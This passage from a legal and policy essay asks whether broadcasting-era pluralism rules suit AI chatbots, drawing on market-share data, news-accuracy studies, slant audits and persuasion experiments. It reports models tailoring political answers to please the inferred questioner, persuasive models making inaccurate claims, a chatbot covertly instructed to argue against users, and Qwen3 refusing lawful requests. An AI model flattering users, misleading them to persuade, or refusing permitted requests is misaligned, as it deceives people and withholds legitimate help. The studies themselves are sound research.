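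Many companies can therefore offer a chatbot, but few can train a leading model. Many of the chatbots on sale run on the same handful of models, so a legislator who only counted chatbots would overestimate their variety. A union that builds its own chatbot also has to persuade people to open it when ChatGPT is already on their phones and Google's answer appears above the search results.

### Which news sources do assistants use, and how accurately?

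When an assistant searches the web, its developer also influences which journalism people encounter. An assistant that answers from its training alone may cite no source. In *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW set out to measure, among other things, how often a political question triggers a web search.

Because chatbots' answers leave no public record, researchers have to prompt the chatbots themselves. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) asked whether chatbot users get reliable information from relevant and varied sources. Their research centre at the University of Zurich, fög (2025), reports that the study needed 1,176 prompts to cover just two assistants and two languages. Such a test can go out of date as soon as a company changes its search system.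 British tests suggest that assistants draw on a narrow range of prominent news brands, so they would send few readers to smaller outlets even if those outlets' articles are freely available online.

The largest study of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

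The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributed mostly to poor sourcing. If the journalists rated similar numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three must have averaged about 35%.

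The 45% figure includes missing attributions, which mislead readers much less than invented facts, which it also counts. The raters were experienced journalists, but they worked for organisations that have a stake in how assistants treat their reporting. The EBU also noted improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies' designs differ too much to compare their overall results directly. The companies have replaced their models several times since 2025, so today's error rates may differ.

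Accuracy and sourcing are also different from balance. An assistant could quote three newspapers correctly and name them all, yet leave out the whole case for a wealth tax. The study supports rules on attribution and correction better than it supports a duty to represent opposing views.

### Would ChatGPT pass the German threshold for dominance?

The German states' media treaty presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion when its television channels reach 30% of viewing over a year, or 25% if the company also dominates a related media market. The rule covers only national television. Applying it to chatbots is hypothetical but useful, because the result depends almost entirely on what counts as the market.

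If standalone chatbots are the whole market, ChatGPT's share is more than twice the 30% threshold, with 62.6% of German visits in September 2026. Momentic's data cover only seven assistants, but the others would need more visits than those seven combined to bring ChatGPT below 30%. The treaty counts viewing time rather than visits, and most visits have nothing to do with politics, but a different measure would have to cut ChatGPT's share by more than half for OpenAI to escape the presumption.

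Google's position is less clear. Gemini's 21.5% share of web visits is below both thresholds, but that figure leaves out the Android app. If Gemini's share in Germany were close to the 27.7% that Sensor Tower found for apps worldwide, Google would exceed 25%. The result would then depend on whether search counts as a related media market.

The market could also be defined as all news sources. Hölig and colleagues found that television news reached 59% of German internet users in a week, news on social media 36% and chatbots 5%. They measured how many people each source reached, not how much time people spent on it, so any share calculated from these figures is rough. The three figures add up to 100, so if each person reached counts equally for every source, chatbots make up 5% of the total. ChatGPT accounts for 62.6% of that, or about 3% of the total. Including radio, newspapers and news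 websites would reduce ChatGPT's share further.

On this definition of the market, OpenAI is far below the 30% threshold for dominance, even on the more generous assumption that the 5% who used a chatbot for news got all of their news from ChatGPT. For ChatGPT to reach 30% of the national total, those people would have to consume about eight times as much news per person as everyone else.

A third possibility is the market for answers to questions, which includes both chatbots and search engines. Google handles the great majority of searches in Germany, so it would easily exceed 30%, while OpenAI probably would not. A regulator applying the same threshold in the same country could therefore find OpenAI dominant, Google dominant, or neither, depending on how it defines the market.

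OpenAI would have good reason to argue for the broadest market definition, as Berlusconi's company did unsuccessfully in Italy, but survey evidence on how people use chatbots supports both sides. Competition authorities usually place two products in the same market if customers would switch from one to the other. People who ask a chatbot to explain what they saw on television are not using it to replace television, which supports defining a narrow market, in which ChatGPT is dominant. But these people still get information from other sources, so it is harder to argue that a company with 62.6% of chatbot visits has a similar share of the influence on their opinions.

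## Do AI models sway opinion or narrow the range of views?

The European judges who upheld balance duties treated television's influence as common knowledge. Researchers have examined the influence of AI models much more closely, in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Their work is relevant to three claims that people often conflate: that the models lean to one side, that they change users' opinions, and that different companies' models give much the same answers. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a model might lean left without changing anyone's opinion, or give balanced answers that contain the same arguments as every competitor's.

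### Do the models lean to one side?

Most studies of political slant give a model a questionnaire written for people. The model must choose from fixed options, such as "agree" or "disagree", and researchers use its answers to place it on a left-right scale. In 2023 one such study placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, but newer models show a similar lean. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all six leaned left on every questionnaire.

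The largest questionnaire had 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, so Törnberg and Schimmel could compare the models with real voters. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

They then took the 500 most divisive questions and added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. The share rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead.

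Törnberg and Schimmel believe the models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. When they asked the models to describe a questioner who had given no identity, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option this person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. So a model may score as left-wing partly because a questionnaire looks like academic research. But a model may instead treat a question that begins "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative's answer, which would be role-play rather than flattery. In either case, a single score does not describe how the model answers different people.

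*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that most users do not force a chatbot to choose from fixed options, so tests that do this reveal little about ordinary use. Someone who asks about a wealth tax usually gets several paragraphs, and any slant may lie in which arguments the answer includes and which it puts first. Even a score near the centre may not indicate moderate views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that very small models score there because they barely respond to the content of the questions.

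A model can also score near the political centre because its strong positions cancel out. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress and answer 46 questions from a national survey of voters. Models that looked moderate overall often held strongly partisan positions, and the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. A regulator who checked only the overall score would miss a model that opposed every wealth tax and favoured open borders.

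Researchers can also ask models to write freely instead of choosing from fixed options. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Röttger and colleagues had models write English texts about debated issues and found the models' positions close to those of US Democrats. This method is closer to ordinary use, but someone still has to decide which side each text favours.

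Political scientists showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 unnamed models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Both groups considered Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

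The agreement between the parties is the most convincing part of this study, because if only Republicans had seen bias, they might have been objecting to unwelcome facts. But ratings capture only what readers notice, and readers who might spot a loaded phrase are unlikely to spot an argument that both answers leave out.

Since these methods have different weaknesses but find the same lean, the lean is probably real, at least by American standards. A shared lean matters for external pluralism because users cannot escape it by switching to another provider. But it does not show that anyone's opinion changes. The models' answers also shift with the questioner's stated politics, which makes it less likely that they push everyone to the left. Conservatives who mention their politics may get their own opinions back, which would reinforce existing divisions.

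### What happens when a model tries to persuade?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion. The researchers arranged more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues, and instructed the models to persuade people of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

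Under average conditions, a conversation shifted people's opinions by 9.4 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Conversation had an effect 41% to 52% larger than that of a 200-word message by the same model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in its American experiments, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the setting.

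The size of the effect depended heavily on choices that developers and deployers make. It was 8.3 points when the model was simply told to persuade and 10.6 when it was told to argue with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer could therefore make its model considerably more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without intending to.

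The more persuasive version of GPT-4o also made more inaccurate claims. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

Developers other than the frontier companies can also build persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A political party with a modest budget could use the same method.

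In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could also change people's preference between presidential candidates. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at two to three points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts it at nearly four points, perhaps because people who initially opposed the candidate moved further. The effect exceeded ten points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which voters had probably thought about much less than they had about Trump.

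For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots directly with an advocate's video in one of two experiments, which together had 19,145 participants. Some people watched the short video, which favoured letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition fees at state colleges, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, the advocate's video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The instruction to use facts, which had worked well in Britain, made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

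These effects look much larger than the British ones partly because Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported the policy afterwards, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues averaged ratings on a 100-point scale. A slight change of mind can turn a neutral person into a supporter.

Models can also outperform skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and let them choose and research the issues. The debaters shifted people's views by about 8 points and the models by about 14. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

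The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This makes it less likely that users will correct a one-sided answer by judging its arguments for themselves. But five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive models, the companies that supply them could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The experiments make this plausible, but in all of them the researchers had arranged the conversation and told the model to persuade. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Ordinary users get no such notice,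 which might make them easier to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

### Do models change minds in ordinary use?

Most chatbots are not instructed to take a side. Aldahoul and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised experiment with American voters. Models instructed to argue for one side moved people over 10 percentage points more than models without that instruction. When the same models discussed the issue normally, the researchers detected no effect, and their data ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

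This is the best evidence that a lean in a model's answers does not automatically carry over to its users. It is limited because participants had only one conversation, while many people use the same assistant for years. A small effect could build up over that time.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied longer exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used the normal version. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

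Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of hidden persuasion corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation corresponds to about 21 points.

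The hidden version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to prompt it. Even users who encountered the arguments changed their minds much less than those in the open conversation, perhaps because passing remarks are not very persuasive. Users of the hidden version also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

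These results are reassuring about the risk of a company secretly inserting its opinions into conversations about household budgets, but less so about the risk to people who raise a political question themselves. Velez and colleagues tested something close to the second case in a side experiment during the first four weeks. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced account of the advantages and drawbacks. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

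This side experiment is probably more informative about a balance duty than the main one, because it compares a one-sided answer with a balanced one on a subject the user has raised. The effect was about five times that of hidden persuasion and nearly half that of the open conversation, although the comparison is rough because the topics differed. The result suggests that the duty would make some difference to people's opinions, but only if they ask about the subject, as the researchers paid these participants to do.

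Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and nearly 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Across a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is a lot of political conversations, but they cover many subjects and probably involve many people who have already made up their minds.

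A determined company might sway opinion more than the field experiment suggests. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's standing instructions, while a developer could also use post-training to make it more persuasive. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. The evidence so far suggests that a developer can influence people who ask about a subject, at least for a few weeks, but has much less influence over everyone else. That is far from control over public opinion, though a shift of even one point could decide a close election.

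### How alike are different models?

Models that persuade nobody could still narrow public debate if they all left out the same arguments. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew attention to this possibility by arguing that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time supposedly fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed this evidence and did not find the two groups. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two essays on the wealth tax will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Much of the similarity came from answering the same request, although some remained after they allowed for this. They also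 got more varied answers by changing the prompt, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the solution was to change the training. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Metaphors are a poor guide to political pluralism. Media lawyers would learn more from comparing ten models' answers on the wealth tax with ten newspapers' editorials on it. If the editorials differed from each other much more than the models' answers did, readers would lose some variety by replacing newspapers with models.

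The studies of slant offer more direct but mixed evidence on politics. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left, which is consistent with Ceron and colleagues' finding that most documents in training data were left-leaning. But Aldahoul and colleagues found that the overall positions of their 43 models varied widely, and American readers noticed a difference between Google's models and OpenAI's. Models that lean the same way can still differ in how far they lean and which arguments they give.

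Models can also be balanced and still give nearly identical answers. If every developer trained its model to answer the wealth tax question as OpenAI's sample does, measured slant would fall, but the answers would become more alike. People who would rather tax land might not find their proposal in any of them.

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, worry about such omissions in a market with a few dominant companies, because a view that those companies' models leave out could become harder to find in public debate. They add that future models will learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, which could make the problem worse. Their argument is legal and theoretical and includes no new measurements. The studies of similarity compare the models' answers, so they cannot show whether readers end up with a narrower range of opinions.

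### Which requests do models refuse?

A developer can also keep a view out of its model's answers by training the model to refuse. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models, on themes such as elections and human rights. Outright refusals had become rare since their similar test in 2024, except from Alibaba's Qwen3, which systematically refused. The researchers link Qwen3's poor result to the Chinese state's control over AI-generated content. Grok 4 received a perfect score on these requests. In Chen and colleagues' first persuasion experiment, no chatbot refused to argue its assigned side.

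Refusing to answer a question does not by itself give a developer much power over opinion as long as competing models answer it, because users notice the refusal and can ask another model. They are less likely to notice when an answer leaves out an argument.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also found some evidence of what they call soft moderation, in which a model adds arguments against the position the user asked it to support. They suspect that this reflects the companies' design choices, since the models probably learned from similar texts. They consider it a mild restriction on free expression. Yet a strict balance duty might require this behaviour, by making a model add the case against a wealth tax when a user asked only for the case in favour.

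## Does the courts' reasoning carry over to AI models?

The judges justified pluralism duties on the grounds that frequencies were scarce, television stations were expensive, the medium was unusually influential, and nobody could be sure that competition would bring every opinion to the screen. A legislature that wanted to extend these duties to AI developers would have to show that frontier models share these features. They share some of them, but not scarcity, on which several of the judgments relied heavily.

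### Scarcity and the cost of entry

When one station uses a frequency, nobody else in the area can use it, so the state has to choose who may broadcast. AI developers also compete for limited resources, such as chips and electricity. But a company that launches a chatbot does not stop anyone else from launching one, so the state does not have to choose who may offer one.

Without scarcity, a balance duty is much harder to justify for a private company that does not dominate its market. The Strasbourg court accepted the closure of NIT partly because the channel held one of Moldova's few national frequencies, and the US Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine because each licence excluded other would-be broadcasters. The absence of scarcity weakens the German reasoning least, since the judges held in 1981 that the duty to legislate would remain after scarcity ended.

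The German court's other original reason was the high cost of programmes. In *(Un-)Level Playing Field im Medienbereich*, an economic study for a German media regulator, Wellbrock (2026) treats fixed production costs, scarce frequencies and economies of scale in distribution as separate problems for media diversity.

The cost argument applies only partly to AI. A trade union that could not have afforded a television channel in 1961 can now publish its own chatbot, but it cannot afford to train a frontier model or easily reach a mass audience. AI resembles the press, where few people can start a national daily even though anyone can print a leaflet. The American judges in the Tornillo case did not accept the difficulty of starting a newspaper as a reason to make an existing one print replies.

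### Reach and suggestive force

The German court later attributed television's special influence to its wide reach, its topicality and its suggestive force. By suggestive force it meant that sound and moving pictures make a report seem authentic.

A chatbot's answer is usually text, so any suggestive force must come from elsewhere. In the persuasion experiments, it came largely from the number of factual claims, and most participants could not tell which of them were true. The form of the answer may add to the effect. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, warn that people who receive one convincing answer may see no need to look further. A page of search results at least shows that other sources exist.

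Researchers now have better evidence that chatbots can persuade people than any of the courts cited for television. But the clear effects came from models instructed to take a side, and models that discussed an issue normally had no detectable effect. Far fewer Germans also get news from chatbots than from television. The courts' argument from television's influence therefore applies in part to chatbots, and would apply more fully if people began to rely on them for political information as they once relied on television.

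### Doubts about the market

In 1981 Germany had no private television market for the judges to observe, so they relied on a prediction that competition might not produce the whole spectrum of opinion. A legislature today can observe the market for AI models. Developers train their models on very similar collections of text, and tests of the leading models have found the same political lean. This evidence gives a legislature more reason than the judges had to doubt that competition will produce the whole spectrum, although other studies have found considerable variety among models.

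One of the judges' worries does not apply to AI models, however. They expected channels that depended on advertising to pursue a mass audience and neglect small ones, because airtime given to one group is unavailable to others. A model can explain a land tax to one user and the abolition of income tax to another at the same time, so the company gives up nothing by serving both.

Commercial pressure may instead lead a developer to make its model agree with each customer. Abiri (2024), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, expects personalised AI to create narrower echo chambers than social media did. The finding that models adapt to a questioner's stated politics gives this fear some support. With such models, the market would supply a wide range of opinion overall, but each user would encounter very little of it.

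A further doubt is that assistants may undermine the journalism they draw on. Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the German media regulators, describe a downward spiral in which good reporting improves the answers, better answers keep readers away from publishers' websites, and publishers then earn too little to pay for good reporting. If this is right, competition among AI companies could reduce variety in the rest of the media. A balance duty would not prevent this, because a balanced answer can keep as many readers away from a newspaper as a one-sided one.

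### Concentration

Of the courts' reasons, concentration applies best to AI models, at least if chatbots count as a separate market. ChatGPT's share of that market would exceed the German threshold for television, but its share among all news sources would not. The German thresholds are hard to apply partly because they were written for a single medium. *Paradigm shift*, a report from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that power over opinion is no longer concentrated in television alone, although the law still assumes it is, and calls for a monitor that also covers online media.

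Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1986 that legislatures must counter dominant power over opinion early, so a German legislature could act before ChatGPT's share of news use approached that of television. The court included power that a company carries over from another medium. This applies more to Google than to OpenAI, since Google can place its own model's answers above the results of the search engine most Germans already use.

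The experiments suggest that AI models influence people who ask them about a subject, and that the effect lasts a few weeks. Some writers already see dominance. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, a study from the European think tank cep, Anselm Küsters points out that one sentence in a chat window now replaces ten links, and warns that a handful of companies will control people's political convictions. That shift is real, but the experiments do not support a claim of control.

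A balance duty may be the wrong remedy even where the market is concentrated. The Italian judges reasoned that balance cannot replace limits on ownership. By that reasoning, a dominant chatbot would still be a problem even if its answers were perfectly balanced.

### Is a mistake hard to reverse?

The German court wanted legislatures to act early because it thought a wrong development in broadcasting could be reversed only in part and with difficulty. A model's behaviour is much easier to change than the ownership of a television network. A developer can sometimes correct it with one new line of instructions, as xAI did with Grok, and users have shown they can switch assistants quickly.

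Other consequences could last. A newspaper that closes because its readers have switched to assistants will probably not reopen when a regulator corrects the assistants. A company that becomes the default on most phones may keep that position for years, as Berlusconi's networks kept their frequencies through three adverse judgments. The argument for early action is therefore stronger for rules about market structure than for a duty on the content of answers, which a legislature could still impose later.

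Early rules can also be hard to reverse. Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as media technology*, cite the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's argument that judges and legislators form their idea of a new medium from its "early, clumsy form", and that their rules then push the medium in a direction that is hard to correct once more is known. A balance duty written for the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered from their training, would not have taken account of the web searches that now shape many answers. The German court's solution was the trial law, limited in time or area, which would suit AI at least as well as it suited cable television.

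### A private answer to a question the user chose

Television viewers receive whatever the station has decided to show, while a chatbot's user chooses the subject and can get the other side in a few seconds by asking. This weakens the case for requiring balance in every answer, because curious users miss little if the model readily produces arguments against its first answer. Some of the case remains, because many people will not ask a second question, and someone who has never heard of a land tax will not ask why an answer about taxing the wealthy left it out.

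The privacy of the answers has the opposite effect. A one-sided television report is public, so the people it criticises can watch it, and a rival channel or a newspaper can respond the next day. They can't respond to a chatbot's answer that only its user has read. Public criticism corrects some of broadcasters' mistakes without regulators, but it works less well for chatbots. This is probably the strongest new argument for some form of supervision. Privacy is also a reason for caution, because a regulator would have to read people's private conversations to check real answers. Testing the model with the regulator's own questions avoids that but shows less about ordinary use.

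The lack of a common programme is a problem for the courts' tests. Both the German basic standard and the French test for CNews apply to a channel's output as a whole and allow small imbalances within it. That makes sense when a regular viewer sees a good part of the output. A chatbot gives billions of answers, but each user reads only a few hundred, so its output could be perfectly balanced overall while almost every user gets one-sided answers.

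AI developers also have no public licence. The Italian court said that a state concession could carry duties, and American law likewise tied broadcasters' duties to their licences. In Germany, licensing followed from the legislature's duty to protect pluralism, so the lack of a licence matters less there. It does affect enforcement, because Moldova could revoke NIT's licence, whereas a state seeking a comparable penalty for a developer would have to block its service. In a case brought by law professors who used YouTube, the Strasbourg court found a violation when Turkey blocked the whole site because of ten pages.

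Broadcasters complain that this difference is unfair. A legal study by the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025) found that licensing and diversity rules put traditional channels at a disadvantage compared with on-demand and online media. That is a reason to treat similar services alike, but a legislature could do so by relaxing the rules for television instead of extending them to AI.

Finally, the courts asked for the range of opinion in a particular country, but one AI model serves many countries. A question in German about the wealth tax may come from Switzerland, which has one, or from Germany, which stopped collecting one in 1997. A proposal to keep the tax is mainstream in Switzerland but meaningless in Germany. Developers could address this by giving the model different instructions for each country, but a duty modelled on broadcasting would require a separate definition of balance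 for each legislature that imposes it.

### Broadcaster, newspaper, search engine or reference work?

Frontier models, like broadcasters, have large audiences and few competitors, but the legal resemblance is limited. *Medienrecht* (2026), Universität Greifswald's lecture notes on the German constitution, defines broadcasting as television and radio. The Constitutional Court left some room for a broader definition when it said in 1987 that none could hold for all time. However, it was considering on-demand services that delivered prepared programmes, whereas a chatbot composes its text in response to one person's request.

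Like a newspaper, an AI developer publishes its own text without a licence and shapes that text through a written policy. But people who buy a conservative newspaper usually know that it is conservative, whereas the main assistants present themselves as helpful to everyone, and OpenAI says that its models should take no stance on contested questions. External pluralism works among newspapers because readers can recognise the differences between them. It would work less well among assistants that lean one way but all claim to be neutral.

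Chatbots and search engines are becoming the same product, according to Landesmedienanstalt Saarland's *KI im Mediensektor* (2026). American scholars argued for years about what a search engine is. According to Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* (2025), Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk compared it to an editor, while Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale thought that its results mainly perform a function rather than state a position. James Grimmelmann thought it was neither an editor nor a neutral conduit, and called it an adviser.

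A conventional search engine directs people to what others have written. German media law calls such a service a media intermediary if it selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into one overall offering. Oster and Busch conclude that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content, even when it summarises a single article, because the summary does not exist in the source. They cite a 2013 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice attributed search suggestions to Google, and a May 2026 ruling in which a Munich court treated Google's AI Overview as Google's own statement. The links beside the answer still lead to other people's content, and a clearly marked quotation still counts as theirs, so the same screen can fall into two legal categories.

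People also use chatbots like encyclopedias and expect similar neutrality from them. But an encyclopedia publishes one article on the wealth tax, which every critic can read and cite, whereas a chatbot can also write a speech against the tax for anyone who wants one.

Of these comparisons, Grimmelmann's adviser fits best because it allows for the user's purpose. A good adviser gives a balanced account to a client who wants to understand a tax, and a partisan one to a client who has to argue against it in a debate. But an adviser owes this duty to the client, while a broadcaster owes its duty of pluralism to society. The comparison therefore supports duties of honesty and disclosure more clearly than a duty to represent every significant group.

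The German court's description of broadcasting as both a medium and a factor in forming opinion only partly fits AI models. A model is a factor because it selects and words the arguments in its answers. It is also a medium because it passes on arguments that other people made first, but television let those people speak for themselves. A union leader in a televised debate on the wealth tax decides what to say and can answer an opponent. A chatbot paraphrases the union's case without the union taking part. The Italian court demanded in 1988 that the holders of different opinions have a place in the medium, and balanced answers cannot give them one, even if they give users a range of opinions.

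### Who has a right to a model's output in Europe?

Article 10 of the European Convention gives "everyone" the freedom to express opinions and to receive information. The Strasbourg court has read "everyone" to include companies, but almost nobody reads it to include AI systems. The legal scholar Katja de Vries, whose work Bassini discusses, adds that an applicant to the court must be the victim of a violation, which a model cannot be.

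Bassini finds it difficult to treat the programmers as the speakers instead, because a model can produce answers that they did not foresee. He bases protection on the public's right to receive information. The YouTube case supports him, since the court let users complain about an order that was not directed at them. On this view, a ban on answers that favour a wealth tax would restrict the freedom of everyone who wanted to read them, whether or not the model or its developer had a right to produce them.

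Oster and Busch go further and argue that developers have rights of their own. These would include the freedom to run a business and, in principle, freedom of communication, which covers the choice of technical means and the distribution of other people's statements. The protection would be stronger the more clearly an answer could be traced to a human decision. A developer that deliberately trained its model to give both sides of the tax question would therefore have a better claim than one whose model had acquired a slant by accident. Bouché and colleagues think developers are unlikely to receive the special protection that the press enjoys, and point out that the companies have tried to distance themselves from what their models produce.

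Online companies have benefited from that distance. European law exempts services that merely store or transmit other people's content from much of the liability for it, so these companies had good reason to deny being editors. If AI answers are the provider's own content, as Oster and Busch believe, that exemption does not cover them, and a developer loses little by claiming editorial freedom.

No supreme or constitutional court appears to have settled how far a legislature may regulate the answers of AI models. In Germany, much would depend on whether broadcasting freedom or ordinary freedom of expression applies. If an assistant counted as broadcasting, a rule that served only to secure pluralism would be treated as shaping the developer's freedom, and the state would not have to justify it as a restriction. If ordinary freedom of expression applied, the state would have to show that the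 balance duty was proportionate. Oster and Busch expect ordinary freedom of expression to apply, so German legislatures would lose the advantage they have had with broadcasters since 1986.

Even where Article 10 applies, a state may restrict expression if the law is clear and the measure is necessary for a legitimate aim, and the Strasbourg court has accepted pluralism as such an aim. Bassini distinguishes between coverage, which means a court must examine a restriction, and protection, which means the restriction fails. Article 10 would cover a balance duty, but the duty could still be lawful.

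### What the scholars would regulate

Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, focuses on power over opinion rather than the type of medium. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she takes this concept from the German Constitutional Court and applies it to digital platforms, which she compares to governments with their own citizens and laws. The advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on whether a chatbot resembles a television channel. However, such power is hard to measure, since the same company can look dominant in one market and insignificant in another.

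In their study for the Council of Europe, Helberger and colleagues look for threats to pluralism in the model and its training data, in the applications people use, and in the structure of the industry. They endorse the American scholar Edwin Baker's view that democracy needs power over public debate to be spread as widely as practical. A duty of balance could improve the applications, but it would leave the same few companies in charge of them.

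Abiri sees generative AI as the next stage after search engines and social media, with the same concentration of control and dependence on algorithms and data. Abiri argues that regulation should aim for media institutions that are both trusted and trustworthy. Two obstacles are business models that reward attention over accuracy and the distance between global companies and local communities. Abiri therefore favours the EU's rules for online platforms over its AI Act, which concentrates on measurable risks, and wants local civil society to help govern the models. Abiri's account explains why a model answers someone in Helsinki despite having little information about Finnish politics better than it explains how a model differs from a social network, which mostly carries what its users write.

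Bouché, Helberger and colleagues agree that language models continue an older development, but object that Abiri overlooks newsrooms, where journalists now use them to research, write and distribute news. They call the models "media technology" to bring press freedom into the discussion. A rule that forces a developer to restrict lawful answers can also restrict a newspaper that builds on its model. Likewise, a balance duty that applied to every use of a model could limit what a partisan newspaper publishes, though European law has left newspapers free to take sides. Bouché and colleagues also draw on the NIT judgment to argue that any one model's pluralism must be assessed together with the media around it.

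Oster and Busch propose a separate category for AI search engines in German media law, with its own duties to secure diversity, because these services both write content and direct people to the content of others. The duties would share the aim of broadcasting law, but Oster and Busch do not want to classify these services as broadcasting or apply that law to them directly.

Others rely more on competition. Verhulst would let people choose among algorithms with different values, and Abiri cites the law professor Jack Balkin, who expects social media companies to treat users better if more of them compete. For AI, the argument is more convincing when applied to competition between models and other sources than to competition among models, because the leading models may share the same omissions. People who use chatbots for news also tend to follow it closely elsewhere, so most of them will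 probably meet the arguments that a model leaves out. That protection would shrink if assistants replaced the other sources or reduced their income.

### What a constitution might require, and what it might permit

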